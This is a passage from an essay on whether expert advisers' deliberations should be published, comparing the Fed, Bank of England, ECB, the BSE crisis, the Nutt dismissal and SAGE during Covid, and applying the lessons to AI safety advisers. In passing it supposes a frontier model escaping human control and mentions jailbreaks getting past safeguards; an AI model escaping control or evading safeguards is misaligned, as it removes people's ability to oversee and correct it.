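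AI advisers also have much shorter records. Some FOMC members had spent decades at the Fed, so one bad call would not have ruined their reputations. The British and American testing institutes date only from 2023, and few people had advised a government about frontier models before then. If publication affects newcomers most, it should affect AI advisers more than it affected the FOMC, making them both prepare more and speak more cautiously in discussion. A few AI advisers were already famous scientists. If they know how good their own judgment is, they may be more tempted to exaggerate than to conform.

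The outcomes are also harder to observe. Anyone can compare an inflation forecast with the official figures a year later. If an adviser warns that a model could escape human control, and the government delays its release, nobody may ever learn whether the warning was right. By Prat's argument, publishing named verdicts is riskiest in cases like this, because an adviser can say whatever sounds most expert without being proved wrong. The risk is smaller for narrow claims that others can soon test, such as a claim that a common jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards.

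Finally, a five-year lag suits interest rates much better than AI. Advice from December 2021 about models that preceded ChatGPT would only now be coming out. But a shorter lag might reduce candor more. FOMC members changed how they spoke even though publication was five years away, and an adviser who expects her words to be published next month has more reason to be careful.

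## How the Bank of England and the European Central Bank limit what they publish

The Fed publishes a full transcript of each meeting after five years. Two other central banks try to hold their policymakers to account while publishing less. The Bank of England transcribes only the part of its meeting in which members make their decision, and releases the transcript after eight years. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a summary of its debates within weeks but leaves out who said what.

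### Separate meetings for arguing and deciding

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets British interest rates. It has nine members with one vote each, and the *Bank of England Act 1998* requires its minutes to record how they voted. The Bank used to tape the meetings to help staff write the minutes, then delete the tapes. It resisted publishing transcripts because some members feared that people would become wary of speaking "off the cuff", according to Central Banking's *BoE says publishing Fed-like transcripts would restrict debate*. After MPs questioned this practice in March 2014, the Bank's governor, Mark Carney, asked Kevin Warsh, a former governor of the US Federal Reserve who now chairs it, to review the practice.

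The committee then met over two days. Warsh (2014) listened to the recordings for *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, and described the two days using terms from management research. On the first day, members tried to solve puzzles in the economic data, testing one another's theories and dropping some of them. Warsh called this mostly "inquiry", in which people share evidence and question their own assumptions. On the second day, each member explained which interest rate they wanted and why, often from prepared remarks. He called this mostly "advocacy", in which people choose evidence to support a view they already hold.

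Publishing a transcript could do much more harm to inquiry than to advocacy, because someone reading out a prepared case has already decided what to say. Warsh therefore recommended transcribing only the second day. He wanted the Bank to stop recording the first day, which also meant Parliament could never demand the tapes, as Congress had demanded the Fed's. In exchange, the minutes would describe the first day's debate more fully, including the rival explanations members had considered and how much weight they gave each. The Bank would also publish the staff briefing papers with the transcripts.

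This design lets members save anything awkward for the unrecorded day. Warsh himself warned that televising the meetings would push the real discussion into informal ones beforehand. He cited Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey, who suspected that something similar had happened at the Fed, though she found that the timing did not fit the 1993 change very well. His plan gives members an unrecorded meeting from the start, which is still better than leaving them to talk informally, because all nine can attend and they agree the minutes line by line afterwards. But if colleagues talk a member out of an objection on the unrecorded day, readers may never learn that she had it.

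### Why eight years

Warsh did not pick the eight-year lag. He recommended something between five and ten years and left the choice to the Bank. He looked at several yardsticks, and Carney mentioned a few of the same ones when he explained the Bank's decision:

| Yardstick | Years |
|---|---|
| Average time that members had served | About 5 |
| The Fed's lag for transcripts | 5 |
| Average British business cycle | About 6 |
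| Two terms for a member from outside the Bank | 6 |
| The governor's single term | 8 |
| The Bank of Japan's lag for transcripts | 10 |
| Average British financial cycle (a long swing in credit and asset prices) | About 13 |

The main argument for a long lag is that members should feel free to change their minds. If the Bank published a transcript while it was still raising rates, a member who had argued for the rises might stick to that view to avoid looking inconsistent. It also takes years to find out whether a decision was right. The argument against waiting much longer is that members would no longer care what the transcript showed. In the Bank of England's record of the press conference, *Publication of the Warsh Review and the Bank's Response* (2014), Carney said that eight years was long enough to avoid the problems Warsh had identified but "proximate enough to be relevant".

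In practice the wait is usually longer than eight years, because the Bank releases transcripts in yearly batches. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Committee dates for 2024* set the first release for 11 January 2024, covering March to December 2015. The March 2015 transcript therefore came out about eight years and ten months after the meeting. Nobody can speed this up with a freedom of information request, because the law exempts the Bank's work on monetary policy. At the press conference a journalist asked Carney whether he would give up that exemption, and he replied by describing what the Bank would publish.

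The second batch of transcripts shows that Carney wanted to cut interest rates almost to zero after Britain voted to leave the EU in 2016, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Carney sought near zero rates after Brexit new transcripts show* (2025). He faced a possible 5–4 split and settled for a quarter-point cut to avoid a "much messier" result. By the time the public read this, Carney had left the Bank, and rates had been near zero during the pandemic and risen again. The transcript was useful to historians and anyone judging Carney's record, but investors and MPs could have used it in 2016.

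Carney was willing to discuss a compromise in a meeting that he knew the Bank was transcribing, which is also mildly encouraging about candor. But one example can't show how often members held back. Researchers can't compare what members said before and after the change, as they did for the Fed, because the Bank had deleted its earlier tapes.

### Same-day minutes and signed reasons

The Bank accepted Warsh's recommendations on the day it published them. It also went beyond them by announcing that, from August 2015, it would publish the minutes at the same time as the decision instead of two weeks later (Bank of England, 2014). Staff needed time to write the minutes, so the Bank divided the meeting into three stages. Members would deliberate on a Thursday, discuss policy the following Monday and vote on the Wednesday. The Bank transcribes only the Monday and Wednesday stages.

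This change may have made the transcribed stages more scripted, because it gave members a long weekend, rather than one night, between the free discussion and their statements. The Bank of England's *Transcript of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting on Monday 30 January 2017* begins with Carney asking for updates on markets and data before members go through their "indicative policy positions".

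The minutes have long shown how each member voted. The biggest recent change is that, since November 2025, they have also included a signed paragraph from each member giving reasons. Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist and a member of the committee, explained in *Evolving UK monetary policy in an evolving world* (2025) that members are individually accountable to Parliament for their votes.

The first set, in the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025), shows differences between members that the vote count doesn't reveal. Five members voted to keep the rate at 4 percent and four voted to cut it. Four of the five in the majority were worried that inflation would persist. The fifth, the governor, Andrew Bailey, thought weaker inflation was more likely but wanted to wait for more data before cutting. His forecast was therefore closer to the minority's than to the rest of the majority's.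 Another member, Alan Taylor, began his paragraph with "I disagree with the central projection", meaning the committee's main published forecast.

So people can disagree bluntly under their own names on the day of a decision. But these nine members have unusual protection, because they serve fixed terms and dissent is normal on the committee. Warsh found that about half of its meetings up to 2014 had at least one dissenting vote, and that colleagues had outvoted the governor nine times since 1997. An AI adviser whose post depends on a minister might write a much blander paragraph. The paragraphs also give members' final positions, so a doubt that a member raised on Thursday and dropped by Wednesday probably won't appear.

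The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Market Participants Group meeting* (2025) records that a group of investors liked the change and agreed that the paragraphs made members' differences clearer. This is not strong evidence, because the meeting took place only a week after the first set came out, and eight of the nine people who had written the paragraphs were in the room.

The law requires the minutes to record votes, but the Bank chooses to publish the signed paragraphs, and a future governor could drop them. A new leader can cut back quickly. Under Warsh, the Fed's new chair, the June 2026 policy statement was 130 words long, compared with the usual 300 to 400, according to American Banker's *Talk less, smile more*.

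### Why the ECB leaves out names

The ECB's Governing Council sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. In 2014 the ECB announced that, from January 2015, it would publish an "account" of each monetary policy meeting four weeks after it took place. The council would then have 25 members, made up of the six members of the ECB's executive board and the heads of 19 national central banks.

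The ECB's first account covered a contentious meeting, at which its council decided to start buying government bonds under its expanded asset purchase programme (Draghi, 2015, *Accounts and accountability*). Readers of an account can see the arguments for and against a decision, but not who made them or how anyone voted, according to the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank.

Mario Draghi, then the ECB's president, had insisted on leaving out names because members could otherwise face pressure at home, according to the Associated Press. Members are supposed to set policy for the whole eurozone, but 19 of them had a home government with its own interests. If the governor of a heavily indebted country's central bank thought the eurozone needed higher interest rates, voting for them would mean supporting a policy that cost her government money. If the government knew how she had voted, it might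 attack her in public or replace her when her term ended. Without names, it can only guess. The fear is reasonable, given that the Fed's regional presidents paid more attention to unemployment in their own districts once they expected publication.

An obvious criticism is that nobody can be held responsible for an anonymous argument. A reader can learn that "some members" opposed a rate rise, but not whether the same members had been wrong before. Anne Sibert, an economist whose work Warsh drew on, recommended that monetary policy committees publish individual votes. The Irish Times' *ECB to publish accounts of policy meetings from January* reported that the accounts would make the ECB more open, but still less open than other big central banks.

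I think the ECB has the stronger argument because of who would hold its members to account. Bank of England members answer to one parliament, which represents everyone their decisions are meant to serve. A national governor on the ECB's council is supposed to serve the whole eurozone, but publishing names would make her more accountable to her own government, which is in the best position to punish her.

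Anonymity is not complete, however. MNI, a financial news service, quoted unnamed ECB officials who disagreed about whether the accounts should reveal more. One thought they might eventually give the number of votes on each side without names. Another objected that journalists would work out who voted which way. A third said that if the aim was to stop members from venting their anger on social media, the ECB might as well publish the numbers and names. If unhappy members complain in public anyway, the accounts mostly protect members who keep quiet.

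Outsiders also cannot easily check whether the accounts are accurate. The ECB promised a "fair and balanced reflection" of the debate, but it writes the accounts itself. In 2014 Warsh reported that it kept its internal minutes closed for 30 years, which means the minutes of the January 2015 meeting will open in 2045 if that rule holds. An earlier check would be useful because *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) finds that the correlation between disagreement in the Fed's transcripts and disagreement in its minutes fell from 0.81 to 0.66 after members learned that the Fed would publish the transcripts. Nobody outside the ECB can run the same test on its accounts, and there seems to be little direct evidence about whether publishing them changed how members argue.

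The ECB's approach suits international AI bodies better than national ones. Some of the people who comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report work for the governments that nominated them. Publishing their comments without names would show what they disagreed about and give them some protection, though not much if only one country was known to hold a particular view. The directors of UK AISI advise a single government, so the ECB's argument for anonymity doesn't apply to them.

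### An eight-year lag for AI advice

On the Bank of England's timetable, advice that UK AISI gave in 2023, its first year, would come out in January 2032, and the letter its directors sent to the Prime Minister in November 2026 would come out in January 2035. AI developers replace their models much faster than that. Z.ai, for instance, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and had released a successor by mid-September.

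Warsh's reasoning is more useful here than the number of years the Bank chose. It takes roughly six years to see how an interest-rate decision turned out, and by then many of the people who made it have left. A single lag can therefore protect members while they serve and still produce a transcript that people want to read. Because AI progresses quickly, a finding about a particular model may lose most of its practical value within months, but the adviser who reported it may depend on the same minister for years. A lag long enough to protect the adviser may therefore leave the finding with little practical value by the time it is published.

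The lag matters less for broader advice. A recommendation to license AI developers could still be relevant several years later, when readers would know more about whether it was wise. But a legislator who wants to influence the decision can't wait that long.

The Bank avoids part of this problem by publishing votes and reasons on the day it announces a decision and keeping back the transcripts. An AI advisory board could do the same, publishing its conclusion and a short account of the main disagreements when the minister announces a decision, and keeping any transcript for later. A regular schedule would probably help too. The committee's members explain their views every few weeks, so a change of mind looks routine, but it would be much more conspicuous in an adviser who publishes one letter a year.

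The committee's members make the decisions themselves, so the Bank's closest equivalent to an AI adviser is the economist who writes the briefing papers. Warsh wanted the Bank to hold those papers back for as long as the transcripts, so that staff would not "pull their punches". Carney added a safeguard that AI bodies could copy. When a decision was made, the Bank would mark the papers that had influenced it, so that nobody could choose the flattering ones eight years later.

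Warsh also declined to recommend transcripts for two other Bank committees whose work is more like that of an AI testing institute. One supervises individual banks and insurers, and relies on their confidential data. The other looks for unlikely events that could damage the whole financial system. Its field was new, and its discussions included a lot of confidential information about particular banks. If it did its job well, the disasters it warned about would mostly not happen, so a transcript might make good advisers look foolish. All of this applies to people who test frontier models. But Warsh was content for the second committee to keep telling the public its conclusions, through records of its meetings and a twice-yearly report on financial stability.

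## British advisers on mad cow disease and illegal drugs

Unlike the Bank of England's rate-setters, who make their own decisions, scientists on British advisory committees can only make recommendations, which ministers can soften or reject. Two episodes offer conflicting evidence on whether such committees should publish their advice. Officials reassured the public about mad cow disease until people began dying of it, and an inquiry concluded that they should have been more open. The government's drug advisers published their advice, but ministers rejected it and then dismissed the chair for criticising them.

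### What the public heard about BSE

Vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) in British cattle in 1986. The disease destroys the brain, and cattle caught it from feed containing the remains of other animals. In June 1988 the government set up a working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to advise on the dangers.

The working party told ministers that the risk to humans appeared remote and that cattle would probably be a "dead-end host", meaning the disease would not spread from them to other species. It added that if this was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious".

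The government published the report, including this caveat, in February 1989, but the caveat got weaker as ministers repeated it. In a written answer in Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, the agriculture minister told MPs that the implications of a mistake "would be serious", leaving out the report's word "extremely". Hansard shows that the House of Lords had heard the same milder wording. The public inquiry later found that people had cited the report for years as if it were settled science rather than a provisional opinion.

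Southwood was more worried in private. In July 1989 he wrote to a fellow expert that injecting people with serum from British cattle carried a "moderately high" risk, according to Farmers Weekly's *Government adviser saw BSE risk to humans in 1989* (1998). Manufacturers used the serum in some vaccines and other medicines until 1991. He was writing about injections rather than food, so he may have thought the letter was consistent with his report, but few readers of the report would have guessed that he was so concerned. Publishing the letter might have made manufacturers change suppliers sooner, but it might also have frightened parents away from vaccines that were protecting their children.

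In 1990 the government set up a standing expert committee, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), which advised that year that any risk from eating beef was minute. The advice assumed that slaughterhouses were removing the brain, spinal cord and other offal most likely to carry the infection, as the law had required since November 1989. Ministers and officials often repeated the reassurance without mentioning this assumption. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed as fit to eat.

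On 20 March 1996 the government told Parliament that SEAC had examined ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease. SEAC thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE.

### What openness could have prevented

Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led the public inquiry. Its report, published on 26 October 2000, filled 16 volumes and some 4,000 pages, according to the government's statement in Hansard (2000). By then more than 80 people had died of the new disease or were thought to be dying.

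The Phillips inquiry concluded that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". Ministers believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent a panic. But the inquiry called the campaign of reassurance "a mistake", because the public felt betrayed when the 1996 announcement came. It said that "trust can only be generated by openness", and that openness meant admitting uncertainty. It wanted advisory committees to publish their reasoning as well as their advice.

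Openness could not have prevented all the harm, because some of it came from honest scientific mistakes. The working party was wrong about the dead-end host, and scientists didn't know at first that a cow could catch BSE by eating about a gram of infected material. The government banned the dangerous feed for cattle in July 1988, but mills still used similar ingredients for pigs and chickens. Traces got into cattle feed, and tens of thousands of cattle born after the ban fell ill. SEAC thought the first ten patients had probably been exposed before the offal rules began in 1989, so even a candid report that February would have come too late to prevent most of that exposure.

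Secrecy and reassurance caused other harm. The inquiry found that veterinary officials restricted information about the new disease in early 1987, when telling more vets would have brought in reports of cases sooner. Later, the government played down the offal ban's importance for human health, even to the people who had to enforce it. Slaughterhouse workers have less reason to remove all the spinal cord if they think the rule exists mainly to reassure shoppers.

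Secrecy may also have made the scientific mistakes last longer. According to a column in The Independent, Roy Anderson, a leading epidemiologist, told the inquiry about his repeated formal requests for the government's data. Outside researchers can't correct an official estimate without seeing the figures behind it.

In *'Too secret...too late'*, Southwood later blamed the agriculture ministry for being secretive, reading scientific advice too optimistically and taking a "soft" line with industry. The inquiry rejected part of this, finding that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers.

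Southwood also told the inquiry that, before the working party started, the ministry's most senior official, Sir Derek Andrews, had said he hoped its recommendations would not increase public spending. Andrews disputed this and said there was no record of such a remark, according to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998). A note of the conversation might have settled the matter. If Andrews had expected someone to publish it, he would presumably have been more careful about what he said.

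### Advice that ministers rejected in public

The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs already published its main reports. British law puts illegal drugs into three classes, with the heaviest penalties for Class A, and ministers must consult the council before moving a drug between classes.

In January 2004 the government moved cannabis from Class B to Class C on the recommendation of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. The council confirmed its view in 2005, and ministers asked for its advice again in 2007, according to UK Government (2008). In its published reply, *Cannabis* (2008), the council said that a majority of its members still thought the drug's harmfulness put it in Class C.

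The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved cannabis back to Class B anyway. This raised the maximum penalty for possession from two years in prison to five, as Dyer (2008) reported in *Government tightens rules on cannabis despite recommendation not to do so*. In a reply quoted in a constituent's *Letter to my MP regarding the Home Secretary's dismissal of Prof. Nutt* (2009), the government said it had also considered "wider issues such as public perceptions" and policing priorities.

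Ministers are entitled to weigh considerations such as public opinion. The council knew more than they did about how cannabis affects the brain, but not about how much weight public opinion deserves. Because the council's advice and the government's reasons were both public, readers could see that the government had gone beyond the council's assessment of harm, and could decide whether its reasons were convincing.

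In February 2009 the council recommended moving ecstasy from Class A to Class B, according to the Home Office's *ACMD review into the harms and classification of MDMA ('ecstasy')* (2009). The government had made clear before the report came out that it wanted ecstasy to stay in Class A, and it rejected the recommendation. Publishing the advice let the public see this refusal too, but it couldn't make ministers consider advice on a question they had already decided.

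### The dismissal of David Nutt

David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the council. Smith had reprimanded him earlier in 2009 after he compared the risks of taking ecstasy with those of horse riding. According to *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* (Corbyn, 2009), he gave a lecture at King's College London that July in which he described the risk of psychosis from smoking cannabis as "relatively small" and said that people who wanted to downgrade ecstasy had "won the intellectual argument". A research centre published an edited version of the lecture in October, and Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt on 30 October.

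Johnson wrote that he could not have "public confusion between scientific advice and policy". He argued in a television interview that a chief adviser could not also be "campaigning against government", as Smith (2009) reported on LabourList. He also told Nutt that a chair who speaks out inevitably appears to speak for the whole council. This is a fair point, because most people who hear "the government's drugs adviser" on the radio won't know whether he is speaking for the council or himself. The Conservatives' home affairs spokesman backed the decision, according to The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*.

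Nutt replied that he had discussed the lecture with the Home Office beforehand and had not exceeded his role. He said his job was "to help the Government and Parliament to do the right thing" (Corbyn (2009), *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*). He accepted that scientific advice and policy are different, but argued that they overlap. A council spokesman said that Nutt had spoken as an academic, according to a newspaper report reposted by the Media Awareness Project, *Home Secretary Sacks Chief Adviser for Saying Many Drugs Are Safer Than*.

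Two members of the drugs council, Les King and Marion Walker, resigned in protest within days of Nutt's sacking, the Institute of Alcohol Studies reported in *Prof David Nutt sacked from Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs* (2009). Three more left after the council met Johnson on 10 November. The Commons science committee asked Johnson, Nutt and two chief scientific advisers for their accounts, and published Johnson's reply, according to the UK Parliament's *Home Secretary responds to MPs on sacking of Professor Nutt* (2009).

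People disagreed about whether the dismissal would put scientists off advising the government. In Times Higher Education's *Reefer madness*, a former chair of the Food Standards Agency warned that it could, and said that by Johnson's standard "I should have been sacked a dozen times". In *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt's Resignation?* (2009), the think tank Civitas saw no good reason to expect this. The council survived, which counts against the gloomiest predictions, but nobody knows how many scientists decided not to apply or how many members became more careful about what they said.

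Ministers also choose who joins the council. In 2019 Alex Stevens, a criminologist, resigned over what he saw as political vetting of candidates. If a government appoints only people who have never criticised its policies, it will rarely need to dismiss them.

### Whether publication brought influence

Published advice has more influence than the dispute over cannabis suggests. The government has usually followed the council, including when it downgraded cannabis in 2004. The best-known exceptions are cannabis in 1978 and 2008, ecstasy in 2009, khat in 2013 and nitrous oxide in 2023. In each case, ministers chose stricter controls than the council wanted. Published advice seems to have the least influence when following it would make ministers look lenient. Private advice might have no more influence, but the public would be less likely to learn that ministers had rejected it.

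On BSE, by contrast, the inquiry found that the government had sought and followed independent experts' advice, sometimes when it could have decided faster by itself. But Southwood's main conclusion was also public, and it was easy for ministers to accept because it was reassuring. Nobody can tell how they would have treated an equally confident warning to stop eating beef, so the BSE case doesn't show that advisers have more influence when they work quietly.

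Nutt also lost his formal role in advising ministers. He later founded an independent committee on drugs, where he could criticise policy freely, but the government had no duty to consult it. An AI safety adviser thinking of criticising a minister in public faces a similar choice, and may reasonably decide that keeping access to future decisions matters more than arguing publicly about a past one. But outsiders may then take the adviser's silence for agreement.

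### The rules on publishing and speaking

The dismissal led the government to write its 2010 principles on scientific advice. In *Principles on the treatment of independent scientific advice provided to government* (2009), the Campaign for Science and Engineering had asked for a code of conduct for ministers. An early draft of the government's principles said that advisers and the government should "work together to reach a shared position", according to the British Ecological Society's *Principles on Scientific Advice to Government Published*. The final version left out this requirement, which would have undermined the committees' independence.

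Under the final *Principles of scientific advice to government*, independent advisers may speak to the media and publish their advice even when it conflicts with policy, subject to normal confidentiality rules. They should say in what capacity they are speaking. The government should not prejudge advice, or criticise or reject it before publication, as it had effectively done with ecstasy. But neither side should "act to undermine mutual trust", and a minister could easily accuse an outspoken adviser of doing that. Evan Harris, who helped write the principles, was still unhappy with the final version, according to Research Professional News' *Government updates guidance for science advisory committees* (2011).

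More detailed rules are in the UK Government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), last updated in March 2024. The code is guidance rather than law, and it doesn't formally cover SAGE, the group that advises ministers in emergencies such as pandemics. Its main rules on openness are:

| Subject | What committees should do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Final advice | Publish it when they give it to the government, or as soon as practicable | The chair and members can decide not to, but should record why |
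| Minutes | Publish them once members agree the text, within three months if meetings are infrequent | Sensitive material can go in a private annex |
| Names | Generally leave them out of the minutes | Minutes should say what any minister contributed |
| Dissent | Record the majority and minority positions and the reasons for them | Name the people on each side only if they ask |
| Non-disclosure agreements | Use them only as a last resort | Publish the number issued |

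The rules on dissent are good. They let ministers and the public learn that a minority disagreed, and why, without learning who was in it. That protects a junior scientist who doubts the majority view. Members who want credit for a warning can ask the committee to name them. On a small committee, though, colleagues and officials will often be able to guess who dissented.

The rules on speaking in public are less clear. Once a committee has reached a position, members should support it and not undermine the committee's authority. Members who give interviews in a personal capacity must not comment on the committee's work. But if the chair and the government can't resolve a disagreement, the chair should be able to explain the scientific advice and evidence in public. Under today's code, Nutt would therefore have had more freedom to discuss the council's cannabis report as its chair than as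 an academic, though Johnson's complaint might suggest the opposite.

The code has no rule for when explaining advice becomes campaigning. A workable rule would let advisers repeat their findings and recommendations, correct a minister who misstates them, and say that a decision went against their advice. An adviser who organises opposition to the decision, or urges voters to punish the minister for it, is campaigning and should probably resign first. Under that rule, the director of a testing institute could say "we advised delaying this model's release, and the government allowed it", but couldn't lead a protest outside the ministry.

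Nutt's lecture falls near this line. When he said that cannabis carried a relatively small risk of psychosis, he was stating a finding, and the council had already recommended downgrading ecstasy. But he also accused Smith of distorting and devaluing scientific research, which attacked a minister's conduct as well as correcting the evidence. Johnson had some reason to be annoyed, but he could have asked Nutt to make clearer when he was speaking for himself. Johnson dismissed him instead, which made it harder for the next chair to know whether defending the council's published advice would count as campaigning.

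## SAGE and the publication of pandemic advice

Scientists advising on a pandemic may have only days, not the months the drugs council could spend on a report. When Covid-19 reached Britain in January 2020, ministers took advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose membership and minutes were secret. The government published both during the crisis, by the end of May, nearly twenty years after the BSE inquiry had called for advisers' reasoning to be public.

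### How SAGE advised ministers in early 2020

The government convenes SAGE for a particular emergency, with experts chosen to suit, rather than maintaining it as a standing committee. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired every meeting on Covid-19, with Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, as co-chair. Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, later led the public inquiry into Britain's handling of the pandemic. According to her report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed. Most of those from outside government were unpaid and had other jobs.

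Smaller groups of modellers, behavioural scientists and others wrote papers for SAGE to discuss. Officials then drafted minutes giving SAGE's shared view, the two chairs, Vallance and Whitty, approved them, and departments across government received copies. The chairs also briefed the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, in person. The other scientists rarely learned what ministers thought of their work. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural group, said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole".

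At first the public saw none of this. Vallance told the inquiry that the government normally released SAGE's minutes only after an emergency had ended, partly so that ministers could consider their options in confidence. That was easier to defend when emergencies were short, but SAGE met about Covid-19 for two years.

Ministers told the public that they were "following the science", using some version of the phrase at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. The phrase implied that scientists had chosen the policy, although ministers were also weighing the economy and other concerns. Nobody outside government could compare the policy with the advice. Vallance thought that people in government sometimes wanted to hide behind the science.

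Keeping SAGE's early advice secret did not make it especially bold. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist in SAGE's modelling group, said the modellers had been slow to study lockdowns in detail in early March because he wasn't sure such measures were politically acceptable. Advisers can evidently hold back even in private if they have to guess what ministers will tolerate. The advisers also made mistakes. The BBC reported that Vallance said scientists had been "wrong" to think they could use restrictions precisely enough to keep the first wave manageable. Outside experts might have challenged this belief sooner if they had seen SAGE's papers in February, though ministers might not have listened.

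### How the names and minutes came out

In late April 2020 the Guardian reported that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's most senior adviser, had been attending SAGE. Hallett found that he went to four meetings in March and April. Officials and political advisers could attend as observers, but they were supposed to speak only to ask a question or clarify a point. Without minutes or a list of those present, outsiders couldn't tell whether Cummings had influenced the scientists.

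That spring Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group called Independent SAGE to give its advice in public. Susan Michie, a psychologist who belonged to both Independent SAGE and SAGE's behavioural group, said SAGE's initial secrecy was the main reason for creating the new group. The Commons science committee was also examining how the government used scientific advice. In its report, which Lowry (2021) reposted, the committee called the delays in releasing evidence, minutes and names "regrettable" but was pleased that releases had since become regular.

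| Date in 2020 | What the government released |
|---|---|
| 20 March | First batch of SAGE papers |
| 30 March | Second batch of papers |
| 4 May | Names of participants who gave permission |
| 29 May | Minutes of every meeting so far |

The first papers came out about a month before the reports about Cummings, so those reports can't be why the government began publishing. Vallance had started the process himself, and most SAGE participants would have welcomed it. But the pressure may well have sped up the release of participants' names.

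Hallett says that from 29 May the government routinely published minutes and papers within two weeks of each meeting, unless ministers were still considering the policy or publication would threaten national security. In the autumn, publication sometimes took much longer. The government took 43 days to publish the minutes of each of the meetings on 10 September (*SAGE 56 minutes*, 2020) and 17 September (*SAGE 57 minutes*, 2020). It published the minutes of the next meeting, on 21 September, after 21 days, so they came out before the other two.

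Other parts of the United Kingdom made different choices. The Welsh government published nearly all of its own advisory group's documents from May 2020. The Scottish group published short summaries from the start but no full minutes until November. Northern Ireland's group did not publish its minutes or even give them to the ministers on the Executive Committee. Arlene Foster, then First Minister, told the inquiry that decision-makers should have had better access to minutes and to the reasons for dissenting views.

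### The advice of 21 September

By mid-September infections were rising again in England. On 20 September Johnson met scientists with conflicting views, including Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. Angela McLean, a SAGE member who later became chief scientific adviser, said scientists recommended a short lockdown at a meeting that day. She did not remember Johnson "saying anything" in response, according to *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told*.

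SAGE met the next day and shortlisted five measures. *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020) records the first as a "circuit-breaker", a short lockdown to return infections to a low level. The others were advice to work from home, a ban on mixing with other households indoors, the closure of pubs, restaurants, gyms and hairdressers, and online university teaching wherever possible. SAGE warned that not acting would lead to an epidemic with "catastrophic consequences", according to Civil Service World's *Ministers accused of 'ignoring own advisers' after rejecting SAGE call*.

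SAGE was highly confident that faster and stricter measures would prevent more deaths, but it called the evidence on the effects and harms of individual measures "generally weak". These statements are compatible because scientists can be confident that fewer contacts mean fewer infections without knowing how many infections start in hair salons. SAGE also told policymakers to consider the economic harms alongside its own assessment, and noted that economists elsewhere in government were analysing those harms.

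Ministers received poor economic advice. Hallett describes a September briefing paper that advised the Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, to "push back strongly" against a circuit breaker. The paper called a circuit breaker's likely economic effects "catastrophic", but did not analyse what would happen to the economy without one. The Treasury's chief economist told the inquiry that no estimate existed of the cost of a lockdown, or of the cost of not having one.

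The day after SAGE met, ministers advised people to work from home, and they soon ordered pubs and restaurants to close at 10pm. They did not order a circuit breaker. On 12 October Johnson announced a system of three local alert levels instead. The government released SAGE's minutes a few hours later.

### What the release changed

The release immediately gave Johnson's critics evidence that he had not taken his scientists' main suggestion. Labour called the documents "alarming", according to the BBC's *Covid*. The next day Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, cited SAGE's advice and called for a two-to-three-week circuit breaker. Ministers had to defend the decision as their own. Robert Jenrick, the communities secretary, said they had taken "robust action" that balanced the effect on the economy. This was more honest than saying they were following the science, and MPs could now argue about whether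 the balance was right.

Some of the criticism would have come anyway. Whitty said on the day of the announcement that he was "not confident" the basic measures in the highest alert level would be enough, The Independent reported. Some of it was unfair. VICE wrote that the government had ignored its own scientists, but noted that it had adopted one of SAGE's five measures within a day.

In its defence, Downing Street cited the "rule of six", a limit on the size of gatherings, among the measures it had taken in September, according to the Inverness Courier's *Government ‘ignored scientists’ advice’ on lockdown last month*. But the rule had come into force a week before SAGE met on 21 September, so it could not have been a response to that meeting's advice. SAGE had also warned that the rule was unlikely to work, according to the inquiry's summary, reposted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry*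 (2025). Because the minutes were dated, readers could check the order of events.

It is much harder to show that the release changed policy. The government kept to its local alert levels for almost three weeks afterwards. On 31 October Johnson announced a four-week national lockdown in England, starting on 5 November. By then the epidemic had grown, and on the day the lockdown began SAGE was working with estimates of 58,000 to 83,000 new infections a day in England, according to *Sixty-sixth SAGE meeting on COVID-19* (2020). Ministers justified the lockdown partly with new worst-case scenarios, so the older minutes may not have influenced the decision.

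Ministers also learned nothing new from the publication. Ben Warner, one of Johnson's advisers, had attended the meeting on 21 September, as had a Treasury official. Pagel, a member of Independent SAGE, quotes evidence in which Edmunds said the failure to control the second wave "was not because of a lack of situational awareness". Wales started a short lockdown on 23 October, but an adviser to the Welsh government had also attended the September meeting. Publication may have made it harder for Johnson to change course, because after Starmer's speech a circuit breaker would have looked like a concession to Labour. There is no direct evidence that he reasoned this way.

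The release probably came too late to do much good. The Doctor, a medical magazine, reported the inquiry's conclusion that if ministers had ordered a circuit breaker in late September or early October, the second lockdown "could have been shorter or possibly avoided entirely". SAGE thought infections might be doubling as often as every seven days, a rate at which they would have grown eightfold in the three weeks between the meeting and the release. At the slower rates SAGE estimated on 17 September, a doubling every 10 to 20 days, they would have grown between two and four times. MPs who read the minutes on 12 October were therefore reading advice about a much smaller epidemic than the one they faced.

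### Abuse of advisers

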